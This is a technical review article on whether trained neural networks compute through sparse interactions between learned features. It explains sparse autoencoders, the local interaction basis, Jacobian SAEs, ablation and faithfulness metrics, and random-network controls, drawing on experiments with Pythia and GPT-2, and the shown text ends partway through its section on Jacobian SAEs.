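# Do trained neural networks compute through sparse interactions between features? The experimental evidence

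## What it means for features to interact sparsely, and how it is measured

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A researcher can print every weight of an open language model and record every value it computes on a given sentence, but each of those values depends on thousands of others, so listing them explains very little. Many researchers hope that this density comes from describing the network in the wrong units, and that in better units each part would depend on only a few parts of the previous layer. They could then draw the network as a readable wiring diagram. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the two situations to computer code, where a programmer can reason about a function that takes five arguments but has almost no hope of reasoning about one that takes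 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

Whether trained networks have this kind of wiring is an empirical matter. The experiments are hard to compare, partly because they count different things.

### Layers, features and dictionaries

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, the list has 512 entries. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer i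 as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the longer list is a neuron, and the values just after the nonlinear function are the MLP activations. More generally, "activations" are any values the network computes on an input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends.

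Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they are poor units for explaining a network. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a layer's activations that each represent one thing. A layer may have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. Because a space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, some of these features must overlap, and measuring one then picks up part of the value of another (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review). If few features are active at a time, this interference is small and rare, and a nonlinear step can suppress most of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks but warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

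A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for recovering such features. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which most of the coefficients z are zero. The directions form its dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than x has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises large coefficients or keeps only the k largest. The sum always leaves part of x unexplained, and this error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

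SAE features make it hard to study what an MLP does, because each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) therefore replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a wider MLP that learns the same input-output mapping with few hidden units active at once. The alternative is to keep the MLP, place one SAE before it and another after it, and examine the connections between the two SAEs' features.

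### The hypothesis and its neighbours

The hypothesis is that a trained network has features at every layer that together account for nearly all of its behaviour, and that each feature depends appreciably on only a few features in the layer before. The influence of one feature on a feature in a later layer is called an interaction, or an edge when the features are treated as nodes in a graph. "Nearly all", "appreciably" and "a few" need numerical definitions, which differ between experiments.

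Sparse interaction is easy to confuse with other kinds of sparsity, such as sparse activation, where only a few of a layer's features are active on each input. SAEs have sparse activations by construction, and ordinary MLP neurons have them too. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured the MLP activations of T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons. About half were nonzero at initialisation. After training, the average was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12%. Even with so few neurons active, the connections can be dense. Three percent of the 3,072 neurons in a T5-Base layer is about 92 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of all 768 entries of the residual stream, so the active neurons in one layer use about 70,000 incoming weights for one token.

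A circuit, meaning a subgraph of the network's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task, can also have few nodes but many edges. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. With every connection among them kept, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections, starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to recover a little over 80% of the preference, or around a hundred edges per starting neuron.

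The number of interactions also depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose the dictionaries before and after an MLP have 32,000 features each, which makes about a billion possible pairs. If each dictionary allows 32 active features per token, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs can interact on that token. This sparsity comes from the dictionaries and is not evidence about the network. The open questions are how many of the 1,024 pairs matter, and whether an output feature depends on the same few input features from one text to the next. A feature that depends on three others at each token, but on a different three each time, may have thousands of inputs over a whole corpus, so the wiring diagram for the model can be large even when the diagram for one sentence is small.

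### Why the choice of basis matters

Sparsity belongs to a network together with a choice of features. Take a layer that computes

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

or, as a matrix, W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Each output depends on both inputs, so all four possible edges are present. Now describe the input by u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and describe the output in the same way by p = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and q = (y₁ − y₂)/√2. Substitution gives p = 3u and q = v. The layer is the same, and it now has two edges, of strengths 3 and 1.

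The new directions are the singular vectors of W. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ with Σ diagonal, so any linear map can be written in directions where each input direction affects at most one output direction. This works even for a matrix of random numbers, so finding sparse interactions in a single linear map is not evidence of structure learned in training.

With a ReLU after the map, neither basis is sparse at both (1, 0) and (1, −1). At the input (1, 0) the layer produces (2, 1). Both values are positive, so the ReLU has no effect and the new coordinates still have two edges. At the input (1, −1) the layer produces (1, −1), and the ReLU sets the second value to zero. In the new coordinates both outputs now equal (3u + v)/2, so each depends on both u and v, which gives four edges. The original coordinates have four edges at (1, 0) and two at (1, −1), where y₂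 is off.

In a deep network, the features of a middle layer are both the outputs of one map and the inputs of the next, and the singular vectors that suit one map rarely suit the other. If the network were purely linear and its later maps invertible, one could give up perpendicular directions, pick any basis at the first layer and follow each direction through the later maps. Interactions would then be one-to-one throughout the network. Nonlinearities prevent this, so the hypothesis is a substantive claim only when one set of features per layer must suit both the layer before and the layer after, over many inputs and across the nonlinearities. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limit in *The Local Interaction Basis* when they built a basis from singular vectors. That choice always gives the sparsest interactions for a single datapoint, but they had no proof that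 it does so for a whole dataset.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that redundancy in networks gives a reason to expect a good basis to exist. Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function. For example, if one neuron always equals the sum of two others on the training data, we can add its outgoing weights to theirs and set its own to zero without changing the network's output on that data. We can also recombine ReLU neurons that switch on and off on exactly the same inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks, they show that each degree of freedom of these two kinds gives at least one pair of directions in adjacent layers that does not interact. They also note that linear steps "do not cost anything" in this accounting, which agrees with the toy example. The argument makes sparse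 interaction plausible, but how much to expect depends on how redundant real networks are, and exact redundancy of this sort is probably rare.

The choice of basis can greatly change how sparse the interactions in a real model appear. Arora and colleagues found that, for the same model and verb task, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. They suggest the nonlinearity is responsible, because it acts on each activation separately and so favours those axes, while nothing comparable singles out the output axes.

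### Measuring the strength of an interaction

The simplest measure of an edge is its slope, the partial derivative Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output feature i)/∂(input feature j), taken at one input. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives, and the strengths 3 and 1 above were Jacobian entries. In a real network, the entries between active features are rarely exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues, who compared Jacobians between dictionary features in trained and random Pythia models, therefore count the entries whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold such as 0.01.

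A count of this kind can fall because the entries are smaller, even if the table is no sparser. Dividing every entry by ten would leave far fewer above the threshold without changing the pattern of strong and weak edges. Farnik and colleagues check for this with Lₚ norms, measures of overall size that give more weight to the largest entries as p grows. If all entries shrink together, all the norms fall at about the same rate. If the table becomes sparser, the L₁ and L₂ norms fall while the L₄ and higher norms stay roughly where they were. The other weakness is that a slope describes the function only near a particular input. An input feature may have no effect on an output feature until it passes some level, and below that level the slope is zero. A sparse wiring diagram implies a sparse Jacobian, but inferring the converse requires further evidence that the function is close to linear.

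Integrated gradients deal with part of this by averaging the slope along a path. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues define the influence of feature j on feature i in the next layer, for input x, as

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ [∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ at z = α f(x)] dα

Here f(x) is the list of feature values, F is the function that maps them to the next layer, and α scales all of them up from zero to their actual size. For example, if an output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an input of 3 is zero, so the Jacobian shows no edge. Along the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, which is what the input contributed. Integrating takes more computation, since in practice one has to sum slopes at several points (Marks and colleagues use ten). The path also runs through combinations of values that the network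 may never produce.

To get one graph for a whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square of the influences over all inputs, so that positive and negative values do not cancel. This also loses information, because an edge with influence 10 on one input in a hundred and none elsewhere gets the same average, 1, as an edge with influence 1 everywhere. A graph that is sparse on every input can therefore look dense after averaging.

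### Cutting interactions and scoring the damage

Slopes and their integrals are estimates, which ablation tests by overwriting part of the network's computation and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning for most activations and may push the network into states it never otherwise enters. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that these two methods remove only the information that varies across the dataset. If every sentence in the dataset stops just before a verb, the information that a verb comes next survives the ablation, so a circuit can pass the test without containing that information.

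Overwriting a feature affects everything downstream of it, so testing a single interaction requires edge ablation, which removes the feature's effect on one recipient and leaves its direct effect on the others unchanged. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues do this with two forward passes from one layer to the next. In the first, they set feature j to zero and keep only the resulting value of feature i. In the second, they leave feature j alone and keep the values of every feature except i. They then combine the two sets of values and run the rest of the network as usual. To measure sparsity, they rank all edges by strength and remove as many of the weakest as they can while keeping performance above a chosen level. The number of edges left is an upper bound on the number needed, because a better ranking might maintain that performance with fewer.

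"Performance" has several meanings here. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of this probability fell by about 10%. Papers on dictionaries often divide the rise in loss from using the dictionary by the rise from setting the whole activation to zero. This fraction can make a dictionary look better than it is, because zeroing a layer may raise the loss a great deal. If zeroing raises the loss by 5, a dictionary that causes 2% of that rise still raises it by 0.1.

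Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next, so an ablation could change the probabilities of all the other tokens without changing the loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), compares the original model's whole distribution p with the altered distribution q, and is zero only when they are identical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it at the last token position to compare a circuit with the full model. KL divergence also penalises changes that improve the predictions, which makes it suitable for testing whether a description matches this particular network.

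For circuits the most common score is faithfulness. Let m be some measure of success on a task, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Marks and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside the circuit C and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Circuit completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest kept. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model 0. A circuit that scores 3.2 alone has faithfulness 0.8, and if the rest of the network scores 0.4 without it, its completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 and 0, so a low completeness is good, contrary to what the name suggests.

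A high faithfulness score means little unless the circuit's size is also known, because the entire network scores 1. The score can also exceed 1 when the circuit omits parts of the network that push the output away from the right answer. It also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that seemingly minor changes in procedure often shifted the scores considerably. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only when the ablation methods match.

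### Why a random control is needed

If an experiment finds that 5% of the edges preserve most of the performance, a random 5% might do so too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by comparing each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and all 75 of its circuits ranked above their random counterparts. This shows that the edges were well chosen, but not whether the sparsity is related to what the network learned. Testing that requires the same analysis on an untrained network.

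In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had the weights from before the first training step. Others had fresh random weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones, either with or without the original token embeddings (the vectors by which tokens enter the network). Another language model then wrote an explanation of each SAE feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. They dropped to about chance only when the researchers fed in noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. A likely explanation is that language is already sparse,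 since most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that structure. The features did differ in that those in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but not in random ones.

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their SAEs at random values, or held them close to those values, and trained the rest on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In a synthetic test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Neither paper measured interactions, but an interaction between two features can be no more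 meaningful than the features themselves.

Comparisons with a random network depend on how that network is constructed. The number of Jacobian entries above a threshold depends on the size of the weights, so an untrained network with smaller weights could look sparser for that reason alone. Some of the random networks used by Heap and colleagues match the weight statistics of the trained network, which removes much of this problem. Even a clear difference from a random network shows only that training produced the sparsity, which may not reflect anything the network learned about its data. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active, compared with the roughly 50% expected before training. A network trained on random labels would therefore be a stricter control for sparse interactions than an untrained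 one.

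## The local interaction basis on toy networks and on GPT-2

In May 2024, researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and several outside collaborators published two papers on sparse interaction. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* contains the theory. *The Local Interaction Basis* turns the theory into an algorithm that picks features for each layer, then counts how many interactions between them a network needs. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, because superposition would make the method more complicated. The basis did fairly well on two toy networks and poorly on two language models.

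### Why free directions in the weights suggest sparse interactions

After training, a network's weights can usually move in some directions without changing its loss. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of three weights with loss w₁². The loss stays at zero as long as w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃, so only one of the three weights matters. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how loss varies with the weights, predicts that training favours solutions with many such free directions and that these solutions generalise better to new data. If so, a trained network's weight matrices contain many numbers that don't affect what it computes. A description without them would need fewer numbers, and many of its interactions might be exactly zero.

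To find free directions, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the chain rule. For a weight that connects neuron j to neuron i in the next layer,

∂(output)/∂(weight) = ∂(output)/∂(input to neuron i) × (activation of neuron j)

The weight has no first-order effect on the output if either factor is zero on every data point. The same is true of directions, after a change of coordinates. So one can discard directions in which a layer's activations never vary and directions that affect nothing later in the network. Finding both at once requires the curvature of the loss, which involves averages over products of activations and gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues simplify it by averaging the activations and the gradients separately and by treating each layer on its own, which they call strong assumptions. This approximation, known as K-FAC, comes from work on faster training. *From Memorization to Reasoning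 in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses it to separate the weight directions behind verbatim memorisation from those behind more general behaviour.

The theory gives less support to sparse interactions than this motivation suggests. The proof that interactions are missing covers redundant activations and ReLU neurons that switch together, whereas the algorithm removes redundant activations and redundant gradients. Removing redundant activations mostly makes the graph smaller rather than sparser. Removing one redundant direction from a layer with 768 dimensions eliminates 768 of the 589,824 possible edges to an equally wide next layer, or 0.13%, and the other 767 features may be as densely connected as before. Any sparsity among the remaining features must come from choosing good axes for them. In a linear network, the algorithm provably finds axes with one-to-one connections, but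 for real networks this was a conjecture to test.

### How the algorithm chooses features

The algorithm requires each layer to depend only on the layer before it. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the attention and MLP blocks, so Bushnaq and colleagues include a copy of the stream in every layer. They also treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

The work in each layer begins with a principal component analysis (PCA). This finds perpendicular directions in the activations and orders them by how much the activations vary along them. The algorithm subtracts the mean, rotates the activations to line up with the principal components, drops directions with practically no variance, and divides every other direction by its standard deviation. In symbols,

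f̃ = D^(−1/2) U (f − mean)

where U is the rotation and D holds the variances. The last step, called whitening, leaves all directions with variance 1 and no correlations. Any further rotation preserves both properties, which leaves the algorithm free to choose a rotation on other grounds.

It chooses one that depends on the next layer. For each data point x, the algorithm computes the Jacobian J(x), whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the slope of feature i in the next layer with respect to whitened direction j. It stacks these tables on top of one another. With n data points, d directions and d′ features in the next layer, the stack has n × d′ rows and d columns. The right singular vectors of the stack become the new axes. They are also the eigenvectors of

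M = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x) = Vᵀ Λ V

so the first axis is the direction in which a small step changes the next layer most, in mean square over the data. Directions with eigenvalues near zero change nothing, and the algorithm drops them. It multiplies the others by the square root of their eigenvalue, which gives the finished features f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V f̃.

A linear example where directions do not mix shows how the local interaction basis scales features. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, but the next layer does not depend on it. Along a second direction the standard deviation is 1 and the slope to the next layer is 3, and along a third they are 2 and 0.5. PCA ranks the first direction highest. The local interaction basis drops it and sizes each of the others by multiplying its standard deviation by its slope, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 for the second and 2 × 0.5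 = 1 for the third.

Computing the slopes requires the finished features of the next layer, so the algorithm has to work backwards from the last layer to the input. It starts with the last layer's principal components, which it centres and rotates but does not rescale. Each feature's size reflects its importance to later layers, so a direction that only affects an unimportant feature gets a small size. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version that takes slopes with respect to the last layer instead of the next one. The results were similar, and they kept the local version because it takes less compute.

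Even so, the computation is heavy for transformers, because every token position can influence all later ones. To save time, the method takes random combinations of the later positions, with each position multiplied by plus or minus one, and computes slopes for the combination. For GPT-2 small, the Jacobians for 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens, took about 24 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

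The edges between these features are the averaged integrated gradients of the previous section. Bushnaq and colleagues found that they could skip the integration for common activation functions. With the biases folded in, scaling every input to a ReLU layer scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the integration path. They then ablate edges, smallest first, and use 10 to 20 trials to find the most edges they can remove while keeping performance above a threshold. Because the features are centred, setting one to zero is equivalent to mean ablation.

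For comparison, they ran the same analysis with principal components as the features. They had no random control.

### Modular addition

The easiest test was a network whose algorithm earlier research had worked out. This one-layer transformer receives two integers x and y from 0 to 112 and has to output (x + y) mod 113. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points, or seeds, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and all five reached 100% accuracy on the rest.

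Such networks tend to represent numbers as waves. They compute quantities like cos(2πk(x + y)/113) for a few frequencies k, and score each possible answer a in proportion to cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113), which peaks when a is the correct sum. A good set of features should therefore separate the frequencies, at least in the early layers.

At a threshold of 99.9% test accuracy, the local interaction basis needed fewer edges than principal components across the attention block in all five seeds. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three seeds and more in the other two. For the seed with the clearest graph, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked, it needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, or 0.8% and 0.5% of the 16,384 possible edges with 128 features on each side. The global version needed 131 and 82.

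These counts are small, but a count of 82 edges could come from either a sparse graph among many features or a dense graph among very few, since nine features fully connected to nine others have 81 edges. Both sparse connections and a small number of features probably contribute here, because most of the features in this network can also be removed without much loss of accuracy. Separating the two effects would require reporting how many of the edges among the remaining features are necessary.

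The features were hardly better than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those for which a single wave explained more than 90% of the variance. Over the five seeds, the local interaction basis had 74 such features and PCA had 68, but without one of the seeds PCA leads by 63 to 61. The local interaction basis was better at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the layer between attention and the MLP, about 14 principal components over the five seeds received input but seemed to affect nothing afterwards, compared with three features of the local interaction basis. The Jacobian step should achieve this, but it concerns which features enter the graph more than how sparsely they connect. In the cherry-picked seed, a clustering algorithm also split the graph into modules for the main frequencies, but it was unreliable on other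 seeds and found no modules in the language models.

### Small image classifiers

The clearest success came from plain MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The five networks, each trained from a different seed, classified 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly, a little above the 41% that logistic regression on the pixels achieves.

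Here the threshold was an accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The local interaction basis needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers and in every seed. About 25 edges per pair were enough, which is 0.7% of the 3,600 edges between the hidden layers and about 4% of the 600 between the second hidden layer and the ten outputs.

Accuracy is a lenient measure for a network that is wrong more than half the time. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the threshold allows a net loss of ten correct answers. The thinned network could change its answer on many more images if it gained about as many correct answers as it lost, and it could change its probabilities on every image. The KL divergence between the original and the thinned network would have detected both kinds of change. Five features fully connected to five others would also give the count of 25.

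One feature, which distinguished animals from vehicles, was easy to identify. In each layer, a single direction of the local interaction basis captured nearly all of this distinction, while PCA spread it over several directions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen vehicle. The AUROC was 0.932 for the direction in the last layer alone and 0.946 for the whole network. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so they tested whether the rest was noise by setting the feature on each image to its average value for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This change gives the network part of the right answer, so some improvement is expected if later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. The result supports that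 interpretation but doesn't show that the other 46% of the variance is noise.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. TinyStories-1M has eight layers and 64 dimensions, and was trained on simple short stories. The threshold for both models was a rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy loss. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this rise as relatively large and the threshold as an arbitrary one for comparing two bases, so a graph that meets it is not a complete account of the model.

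In GPT-2 small, 80 to 95% of the edges across an attention or MLP block could be cut, whichever basis was used. The local interaction basis was slightly sparser in some early attention blocks and in most MLP blocks, but the results were noisy. In Apollo Research's summary of the two papers, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that it improved on PCA "not at all" for this model.

With 768 features on each side, cutting 80 to 95% of the edges still leaves between 29,000 and 118,000 edges for each block, or between 38 and 154 inputs for the average feature. The true counts may be higher, since the graph's layers include a block's own activations as well as the residual stream and can have more than 768 features.

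| Network | Threshold | Block or layers | Edges kept | Possible edges | Kept per receiving feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, one seed | 99.9% accuracy | attention | 133 | 16,384 | 1.0 |
| Modular addition, one seed | 99.9% accuracy | MLP | 82 | 16,384 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy within 0.1 points | hidden to hidden | about 25 | 3,600 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 small | loss rise below 0.1 | attention or MLP | 29,000–118,000 | 589,824 | 38–154 |

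The numbers of possible edges in the table are the products of the layer widths. An average below one means many features in the receiving layer have no edges left.

The test also thins only one pair of layers at a time and leaves the rest of the network intact. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks. If the increases in loss added up, thinning all of them would raise the loss by up to 2.4, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall to about an eleventh of its original value. The actual increase could be larger or smaller, but a wiring diagram of the whole model that raised the loss by only 0.1 in total would need more edges per block than the table shows.

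The local interaction basis did better on TinyStories-1M, where it was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP block. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly describe the gain as going from 80% of edges cut to 90%. With 64 features per layer, that would leave about 410 edges instead of 820, or six inputs per feature instead of 13. It is unclear whether the smaller model suits the method better, because they computed its Jacobians on 10 million tokens, about twenty times as many as for GPT-2 small, and the basis may simply have been more accurate. They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data, because the same improvement there would still have left a graph too dense to be useful. With 90% of edges cut, it would have had about 59,000 edges per block.

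Inspecting the GPT-2 graph was not very informative. The sparsest parts were the layer norms, which rescale the activations before each block and so have mostly one-to-one connections. Across attention, two features that track a token's position in the text had strong edges to most of the others. Position explained about 97% of the variance of the four most important features in the middle of the model. Most of the rest were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", but also to text that fits no such rule. The principal components looked much the same, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark that features from SAEs seemed easier to understand than their own.

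### Interpreting the failure

The result on GPT-2 is evidence that at least one of three claims is false: that the model's features interact sparsely, that each layer has at most as many features as dimensions, and that this algorithm would find those features. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the second claim is false. A small example shows why the test would fail if a layer had more features than dimensions.

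A network can be sparse in terms of its own features and still be completely dense in every basis. Suppose a layer stores three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, and only one is active at a time. Each passes through a ReLU to its own counterpart in the next layer, where the three counterparts are arranged in the same way. Between features, the network has three of nine possible edges. A basis for a plane has only two directions, so it describes the same computation with two inputs and two outputs. An edge between an input direction and an output direction is missing only if no feature contributes to it. At most one feature can be insensitive to the input direction, and at most one can fail to move the output direction, so at least one feature always contributes. All four edges are therefore present in any basis.

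If GPT-2 stores several thousand features in 768 dimensions, the same thing would happen on a larger scale, and the edge counts would reveal little about how its features interact. Dense interactions between features would produce similar counts, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, and a better basis would not change that. The comparison with PCA does suggest that the new method contributes little to the removal of 80 to 95% of the edges, since PCA ignores interactions altogether and still allows nearly as many to be removed. Probably many directions in GPT-2 have little influence on the next layer in either basis, so their edges can be removed with little effect.

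*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post from Apollo Research, describes one problem that the local interaction basis would solve and another that it would not. In the first, an MLP with ten ReLU neurons computes an approximation of x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden layer affects the output, and an analysis of the activations alone cannot identify it. The local interaction basis would find it, because the slopes all lie along that direction and the algorithm would drop the other nine. In the second, an MLP with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, so 80,000 directions matter, and a basis can include at most half of them. The post still defines a model's features as those that give the most structured graph with the fewest edges, so its objection is to the method of finding them.

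Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to extend their method to more features than dimensions. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) does something close to this. It takes singular vectors of a Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, emphasises the directions with the most effect downstream, and then trains an SAE on the result. It averages the Jacobian itself, so slopes of opposite sign on different inputs cancel, whereas the local interaction basis averages their squares. Its purpose also differs, since it is meant to make better use of the SAE's capacity rather than to make the connections sparser.

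The Apollo researchers themselves turned to decomposing a network's weights directly. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that the features a model uses need not form a basis or even a dictionary for its activations, in which case a larger dictionary would not be enough. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) began with toy networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters.

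## Jacobians between dictionary features in trained and random Pythia models

The local interaction basis could not use more features than a layer has dimensions. In 2025, Farnik and three colleagues at the University of Bristol published a method without this limit, called Jacobian SAEs. It places one sparse autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, and trains the pair with a penalty on the interactions between their features. The researchers also applied the method to transformers with random weights, a control that was missing from the work on the local interaction basis.

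### Two dictionaries around one MLP

One SAE learns a dictionary for the vectors x that enter the MLP, and the other learns a dictionary for the vectors y that leave it. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature values on each token. To see how output features depend on input features, Farnik and colleagues turn the input features back into an approximate MLP input, run the model's own MLP on it, and encode the result with the output SAE. In symbols, read from right to left,

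f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

where τ_k keeps the k largest input features, d_x is the decoder of the input SAE, f is the MLP and e_y is the encoder of the output SAE. The Jacobian J of this function has one entry for every pair of an input feature and an output feature.

Training minimises

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The two MSE terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions x̂ and ŷ. The last term is an L₁ penalty, a sum of absolute values. It pushes small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it tends to leave a few large entries and many close to zero. With λ = 0, the two SAEs train independently as ordinary SAEs. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

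The residual stream of Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and Farnik and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features, or 65,536. The full Jacobian therefore has about 4.3 billion entries for each token. They set k to 32, so only 32 features are active in each dictionary for a given token. The function τ_k gives every inactive input feature a slope of zero, and the output SAE's selection does the same for inactive output features. At most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, or one in 4.2 million, can therefore differ from zero.

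The dictionaries impose this limit, so the experiment measures only how concentrated the 1,024 entries are. If 32 entries are large and the rest negligible, each output feature could depend on a single input feature, whereas if all are similar in size, each depends on all 32 input features.

Ignoring the other 4.3 billion entries also makes the penalty affordable. For the active features, the chain rule gives

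J = (E W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ D)

Here D contains the decoder vectors of the active input features, E contains the encoder vectors of the active output features, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and φ′(z) is the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added only about six minutes to the time needed to train two SAEs.

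### How much the penalty concentrates the slopes

Farnik and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens and measured the Jacobian on 10 million tokens of web text, which gives 10.24 billion entries between active features. Jacobian SAEs had far fewer entries above small thresholds, such as 0.01, than ordinary SAEs did. Layer 3 of Pythia-70M showed the same pattern.

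Farnik and colleagues compared Lₚ norms in layer 4 of Pythia-70M over a million tokens and found that most of this drop came from a real increase in sparsity. The Jacobian's entries also shrank slightly overall, which explains a small part of it.

Typical slopes in Jacobian SAEs are small and differ a lot between models. For each pair of features, Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute slope over the tokens where both were active. The median of these averages was 0.0087 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 0.0045 in layer 7 of Pythia-160M and 0.0007 in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.01 is just above the median in the smallest model and about 15 times the median in the largest.

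One of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410M links two features that are active just before the "'t" of negative contractions, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". The slope between them reaches 0.40, nearly 600 times the median. In one example, the input feature has a value of about 19 and the output feature about 6. The input value times the slope is nearly 8, so this input alone could account for the whole output feature. A readable wiring diagram needs connections like this, but this pair comes from the extreme end of the distribution. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable but warned that interpreting them properly is subtle.

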